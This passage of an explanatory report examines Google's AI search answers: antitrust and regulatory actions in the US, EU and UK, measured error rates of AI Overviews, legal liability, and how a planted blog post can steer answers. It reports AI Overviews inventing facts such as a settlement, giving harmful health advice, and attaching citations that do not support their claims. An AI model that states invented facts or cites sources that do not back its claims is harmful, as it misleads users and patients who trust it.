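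Penske's case depends largely on whether AI answers are a separate product from search. If they are just a better results page, Google is using the pages it copies as it always has, and there is no second product to tie. If they are a separate product that competes with publishers, Google required publishers to help a competitor in order to appear in search. The new control weakens Google's position somewhat, because it shows that Google can rank a page without using it in AI answers. But the law may still treat features that engineers can separate as one product, and Penske also has to show harm to competition, not only to itself.

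Law360's page on the case listed no ruling on the dismissal as of mid-May 2026, but the court may have ruled by December.

A loss to Penske alone would cost Google little. A successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses under American antitrust law. If Penske proved losses of $50 million (an invented figure), Google would owe $150 million, about as much as its search business took in every six hours in 2025. The larger danger is that thousands of other publishers could use the same argument. The new control doesn't remove their claims for earlier losses, although it gives a court less reason to order a change in the product. An order requiring Google to get permission before using a site would go much further than the control, because Google would lose the material of every owner who did nothing.

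### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its investigation on 9 December 2025. It was concerned that Google used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without "appropriate compensation", and that publishers could not refuse without losing access to Search, according to *Google faces new EU antitrust probe for allegedly using publisher, YouTube content* (The Current, 2025). The Commission is also examining how Google uses and pays for YouTube videos, according to *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (Sinico, 2025).

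The legal basis is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the matching Article 54 of the agreement that extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Both prohibit a dominant company from abusing its position. PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers' AI advantages in data and infrastructure access* describes a second concern, that Google disadvantages rival AI developers by giving itself privileged access to content. Article 102 lists unfair trading conditions as a form of abuse, so the Commission can directly challenge the terms Google imposes on publishers, whereas Penske has to challenge them under American rules on tying and monopolization.

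Google may defend itself here with the arguments it made to the CMA, which took up the same complaint. It told the CMA that Search is an integrated product rather than a collection of separable features, and that special rules could restrict it more than its AI rivals. It can now add that any site in the world may opt out of its AI answers. That helps answer the complaint that sites couldn't refuse, but only from August 2026 onward. It doesn't settle whether Google should have paid for the content it used before then, or whether it should pay the sites that stay.

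The investigation was still open in June 2026, when the CMA said it could affect the CMA's own rules. European antitrust investigations have no fixed deadline and often take years, so it may well have still been open in December.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which for Alphabet would be about $40 billion based on 2025 figures. Fines are usually far lower. The $5.2 billion European fine over Android that Alphabet paid in the third quarter of 2026 was about an eighth of that maximum. Having to pay publishers could cost Google more over time. If it had to pay European publishers $1 billion a year, the total would pass the Android fine within six years. The Commission could also order Google to give rival AI developers access to content on fairer terms, which would remove an advantage that Google can't easily replace with money.

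### Britain's rules for AI answers

Britain acted faster because its law doesn't require the CMA to prove an abuse first. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market, and then set rules for its conduct. It gave Google that status in general search on 10 October 2025. On 3 June 2026, it imposed the requirement covering publishers' content, its first conduct requirement for any company.

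The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let sites withhold their content from training and grounding, inside and outside Search. Google must not rank sites lower in the ordinary results for doing so. It also may not get around a refusal by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it may still use open-source datasets that contain the same pages. Many publishers saw this exception as a loophole. The CMA replied that these datasets are available to everyone, so Google's position in search gives it no special advantage in using them.

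Google must also credit its sources clearly and tell publishers how often their material appears in AI answers and how often people click on it. When Google launched its new reports in June, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) listed appearances but no clicks, and Schwartz found in September that the reports still lacked click figures.

Google objected to several parts of the plan, including a control for individual pages, which it said would require constant recrawling, cost both Google and publishers money, and confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and pointed out that Google already offers page-level controls for other purposes. Google later accepted that it could build the control in nine months.

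Publishers and Google also disagreed about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. Publishers feared that Google would fine-tune its search models on pages it could no longer use for grounding. Google replied that a ban could make it worse at judging those pages' relevance in ordinary search. The CMA included fine-tuning in its rules because it expected the costs to be modest. Google doesn't have to remove material that its models have already learned from.

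Google won on the larger question of whether it had to use separate crawlers for ordinary search and AI. Many publishers wanted this so that they could block the AI crawler and see for themselves what each one collected. Google called it an extreme structural remedy. Publishers noted that Google already ran several crawlers, but the CMA found these a poor comparison because Googlebot alone made up about half of all web crawling in May 2025, against 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for the rest of its crawlers combined. The CMA concluded that better controls would work about as well as separate crawlers and cost much less. Even with two crawlers, Google could pass pages from one system to another internally, so the CMA would have to monitor it in either case.

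The requirement doesn't make Google pay for content. The newspaper group DMG Media and the consumer organization Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA expects that sites able to withdraw will negotiate from a stronger position. That argument is weaker for a single site that Google can replace, and some publishers may sign away the option to withdraw. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing. The CMA has said it will bring forward further measures on a "fair exchange of value" if needed.

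Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to add the control for individual pages, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). It is too early to judge whether Google has complied. Google must report to the CMA every six months in the first year, and the CMA can fine it up to 10% of worldwide revenue for a breach.

The CMA doesn't expect withdrawals to reduce the quality of Google's answers much, because Google has a very large index and can pay for what it needs. Few sites have left so far, which supports that view. The click figures could cost Google more than the withdrawals. If the figures show that AI answers send few visitors, publishers can use them to demand payment or support a lawsuit.

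The rules also limit how far Google can merge AI answers with the rest of Search. Google told the CMA that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as a "unified experience", and the personal agent on its roadmap would go further. The requirement protects a site's place in the ordinary results, but this does little for the site if people stop looking at those results. The CMA noted the redesign Google had announced two weeks earlier and said it would watch whether agents changed how Google uses publishers' content.

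### Decisions on ranking, data and choice

In July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million, but not for using publishers' content in AI answers. The fines came under the Digital Markets Act, a European law that sets duties for very large platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for favoring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions in its app store. The CMA has also gone beyond publishers' content. The main measures are:

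| Measure | What it involves | Does it cover AI answers? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU decision on Search | Equal treatment of rival services in the results | Under discussion | Fine and order, 23 July 2026 |
| EU decision on Google Play | Freedom for app developers to point customers to cheaper offers | No | Fine and order, 23 July 2026 |
| EU sharing of search data | Data on rankings, queries, clicks and views for rival search engines | Not directly | Proposed in April 2026; final decision due by 27 July |
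| UK fair ranking | Fair treatment in unpaid results and notice of significant changes | Yes, including AI Overviews | Imposed in June 2026 |
| UK choice screen | Up to 12 search services for users to choose from, possibly including AI assistants | No | Still a proposal in late October 2026 |

The European decision on Search is based on Article 6(5) of the Act, which prohibits a platform from ranking its own services above those of others (Kirkwood, 2026, *The high stakes behind the EU's €890m Google DMA fine*). The decision names nine Google services, including shopping units and a solitaire game, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. The fine for Search, about $524 million, was less than the search business's average daily revenue in 2025.

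Google had 60 days to comply, until about 21 September, or risk further penalties. These are capped at 5% of worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros and gives it 60 days* (2026). Under the Act, the percentage applies to average daily turnover, so Google could owe at most about $55 million for each day of delay. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission had already called Google's proposed changes to Search "substantial progress towards compliance", so the highest penalties are unlikely.

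The decision could still affect AI answers. Axios reports that the Commission and Google will continue to discuss what it means for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some shoppers can already pay without leaving AI Mode, which uses Google's own product database. If the rule on equal treatment applied there, a price comparison site could demand the same chance to appear in an answer about running shoes. Google would then have to redesign a part of AI Mode that it hopes will make money.

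The proposal on search data would help rivals more directly. Google would have to provide the data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes measures to Google on sharing search engine data* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes Google to share search data access under new digital rules* (2026) reported that the binding decision was due by 27 July. Like the data sharing ordered in the American monopoly case, the proposal would let rivals learn from searches made on Google, which would weaken an advantage Google gets from its size. Chatbot companies would benefit only if they qualified as search engines.

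Britain's fair ranking rule applies to AI Overviews as well as ordinary unpaid results, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*. The rule limits Google's freedom to change, without warning, how it selects sources. Chrome users on computers and iPhones could not skip the proposed choice screen, which could list AI assistants beside search engines, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*. The CMA was still analyzing responses in late October, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026). If the screen goes ahead, people in Britain could make a chatbot their default in Google's own browser, and Google would lose those searches and the chance to show ads on them.

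## Wrong answers and who is responsible for them

Google is accountable for the content of its AI answers. On a classic results page, a false statement comes from another website and appears under that site's name, beside other results that may contradict it. In an AI Overview, Google's model selects the sources, chooses which to rely on and writes the text.

In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when the wrestler had died. The AI Overview answered that there were "no credible reports" of his death, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Google's ranking had found the right page, with a Daily Mail headline about Hogan's death, but the AI Overview just above contradicted it.

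The first errors in AI Overviews were easier to spot than some later ones. After the launch in May 2024, some overviews suggested putting glue on pizza or eating rocks, and Google said it would show summaries for fewer kinds of search, according to a Search Engine Journal article on *The Guardian*'s later investigation of AI Overviews. More recently, an AI Overview stated that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. That date is plausible, but the museum opened in May 1986.

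### How often the answers are wrong

Four tests give the best recent measurements. The AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions with known answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used 55,393 searches trending in March and April 2026. After the redesign, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested AI Overviews and AI Mode from accounts set up for children of 11 and 15 (*Google Search*, 2026). In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026).

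| Test | Correct answers | Statements supported by the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | 91% | 67% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Not measured | 89% |
| Common Sense Media | 85–90% in AI Overviews, 90–100% in AI Mode | Not measured |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 54% of the available points for accuracy | About 57% |

Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare each answer with the known correct answer, and its own model to check every claim against the passages Google cited. It found that 39% of the AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported. That figure may be too low, because a single unsupported extra detail can make an answer fail, and Oumi did not check the rest of each cited page. Oumi sells tools for building claim-checking models.

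Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version made by Google differ by no more than about three percentage points. That largely answers the complaint about mistakes, but not the one about unrealistic questions.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* used real searches and whole pages, and found fewer problems. Of 98,020 claims, 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. These percentages may be too high, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts, and some live data, such as temperatures, had changed before they checked. The study compared claims with the cited pages, so a claim it counted as unsupported could still be correct,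 and one it counted as supported could be wrong if the page was wrong.

The two academic studies disagree most about health. Cited pages supported 95% of health claims in the first study and about 57% of cited statements in the second. The first study covered 74 AI Overviews on trending health topics. The second, by Agnoli and colleagues, used a stricter checking model and questions written to resemble conversations with a chatbot, with a median length of 31 words. They corrected for the model's strictness, but the uncertainty range is still 45% to 69%.

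To score accuracy, an AI model marked the answers against lists doctors had written for each question, covering what a good answer should include and which claims it should avoid. Missing information accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so a score of 54% doesn't mean that 46% of the answers were false. More worryingly, the AI Overview made an inaccurate or harmful claim that doctors had said to avoid in 22% of the 2,065 questions where they had named one.

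False assumptions in a question cause another kind of error. Common Sense Media asked about events that had not happened, such as a Senate vote "yesterday" on a day without one. AI Mode rejected the assumption about 80% of the time and AI Overviews about half the time. An AI Overview invented a $400 million settlement when asked for the outcome of an unfinished American case against TikTok. Google called the queries "contrived" and said it could not reproduce the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Failure to reproduce an answer proves little, because 43% of repeated history questions produced materially different answers. Common Sense Media's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though it says they have no role in its tests.

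For one million searches, the number of wrong answers is:

**searches × share with an AI Overview × share of AI Overviews that are wrong**

If AI Overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, as in the study of trending queries, and had Oumi's error rate of 9%, Google would give about 12,300 wrong answers per million searches. At the 43% share that Similarweb measured in the United States, it would give about 38,700. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports an estimate of 225 billion wrong answers a year from five trillion searches, or 45,000 per million, which at a 9% error rate implies that AI Overviews appear on half of all searches.

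These estimates assume that Google makes mistakes on ordinary searches as often as on SimpleQA. The true rate is probably lower for easy questions, though it could be higher for complicated ones. The estimates also count only wrong answers to the question asked, and leave out false details in otherwise correct answers.

### The liver test answers

In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation of health answers in Google's AI Overviews, after showing the answers to charities and medical experts. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too weak for treatment. Another Overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of a cancer charity said was completely wrong.

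The answers about liver tests were misleading in a different way, because they gave many numbers for the normal range without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. If an answer gave an upper limit of 50 when the right limit for a patient was 35 (both numbers are invented), a patient with a result of 42 would conclude that nothing was wrong and might skip a follow-up appointment. This could happen even if the 50 came straight from a reputable page.

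Google first replied that many of the Guardian's examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It then removed the AI Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that both searches now returned short extracts from websites. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Even if every number in the liver answers was accurate, the answers could still be unsafe to rely on.

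Android Authority noted that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases, so a patient who worded the question differently could still get one. Google also kept showing summaries for health questions in general. In September, AI Overviews appeared on 96% of those Agnoli and colleagues asked, and the riskiest questions were the most likely to get an answer with no sources.

In November, Liver UK joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and other British health charities in asking the government to set safety standards for AI health information and monitor its effects on patients (Liver UK, 2026). Nobody outside Google can currently do that monitoring well. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that when AI advice harms someone, no record exists outside the company's platform and the person has no way to report it.

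### Hosting other people's words and writing one's own

In many countries, companies have more legal protection when they carry other people's statements than when they make their own. In the United States, the main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a blog falsely accuses a plumber of fraud, the plumber can sue the blogger for defamation but not Google for listing the blog. The protection doesn't cover information that the service created or developed, even in part.

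Section 230 has protected Google even when its software garbled a result. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because Google's excerpt from a page of court cases joined his name to the entry above it, which concerned indecency with a child. A federal appeals court ruled for Google because the words came from another site.

Whether Section 230 covers AI answers is still unsettled. Google can argue that its model, like the software behind that extract, only condenses what websites say. A plaintiff can reply that an extract copies words whereas the model writes new ones, which makes Google at least partly their author. Google's argument is fairly good if an AI Overview repeats the blog's accusation and links to it. It is much weaker if no website ever accused the plumber, because Google can't point to anyone else who provided the information. The 7% of claims that appeared in none of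 the cited pages are therefore the riskiest for Google, although some may come from pages it didn't cite.

Losing this protection would not make Google liable for every mistake. A plaintiff would still have to show that a false statement harmed their reputation and that Google was at fault. Public figures have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is a difficult test to apply to software. Getting the date of Bob Marley's museum wrong defames nobody, but a small company could lose customers over an invented fraud settlement.

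On 24 July 2026, Google lost its attempt to end an American suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google defamed him. Starbuck's complaint is about Google's chatbots and AI models rather than AI Overviews, so even a win for him would not settle how the law treats a summary that links to its sources.

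In June, a Munich court went further in a case about Search itself, ruling that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that Google is liable for false claims in them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, notes that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it stands. Google challenged the ruling within days, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but Google can't easily write answers differently for Germany alone.

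Defamation law doesn't help the liver patient, because the misleading answer damaged nobody's reputation. The patient would have to sue for negligence or a defective product, and American courts have been reluctant to allow such claims over published information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms, and an appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. Google is closer to the book's author than to its publisher, so the precedent may not protect it. The patient would also need to prove what the answer said, which is hard if repeating the search produces a different answer.

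### Better answers that few people check

Google says that the vast majority of AI Overviews are accurate and that it keeps improving them. Oumi's results support the claim of improvement. Between October and February, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%. Google has since introduced newer models, so the February figure may be out of date. But the answers also became harder to check, because the share of correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

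Using search results also seems to make the model more reliable. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time when it worked alone, and Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on Search. Their sources are often good, too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 14% of their citations led to social media and similar sites, compared with 50% of all links on the first page of results. But the top three ordinary results, which people are most likely to open, scored slightly higher for credibility than the AI Overviews' sources.

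This reliance on websites lets outsiders plant false answers. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that named him the winner of an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs. Google called most such examples "unrealistic searches", and few people would search for that. But a company could use the same method to praise its own product in the answer to a question that many shoppers ask.

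In small print under an AI Overview, Google advises people to double-check the answer, but few seem to use the links to do so. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who covers AI, admits to usually trusting the summaries. Someone who makes ten searches a day, with summaries on 43% of them and an error rate of 9%, would get a wrong answer every two or three days. If they clicked on cited sources at the 1% rate Pew found, they would open a source for one of those wrong answers about once every eight and a half months.

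Opening the source is also a less useful check than it seems. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported a health answer and the answer's scores for accuracy and completeness. Answers without citations scored about as well as the rest. The model may be relying on what it learned in training and adding links afterward, though the study can't establish this. Yet people trust AI answers more when they come with citations, according to research that Agnoli and colleagues cite.

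People who don't notice errors have no reason to leave Google because of them. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw AI Overviews were no more satisfied than those who didn't. This gives only weak support to Google's claim that the summaries are useful, but it doesn't show that users have turned against them either. Some people in the AI Mode experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues did turn to rival search engines, but they had lost the ordinary results altogether, so their reaction may have had little to do with accuracy.

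Google's wrong answers also give people little reason to prefer a chatbot. Pratik Verma, who runs a company that helps businesses understand AI, told the New York Times that Google's answers were about as accurate as those of any leading AI system. Someone who wants to avoid AI errors would do better with a page of links, which Google still offers under its "Web" tab.
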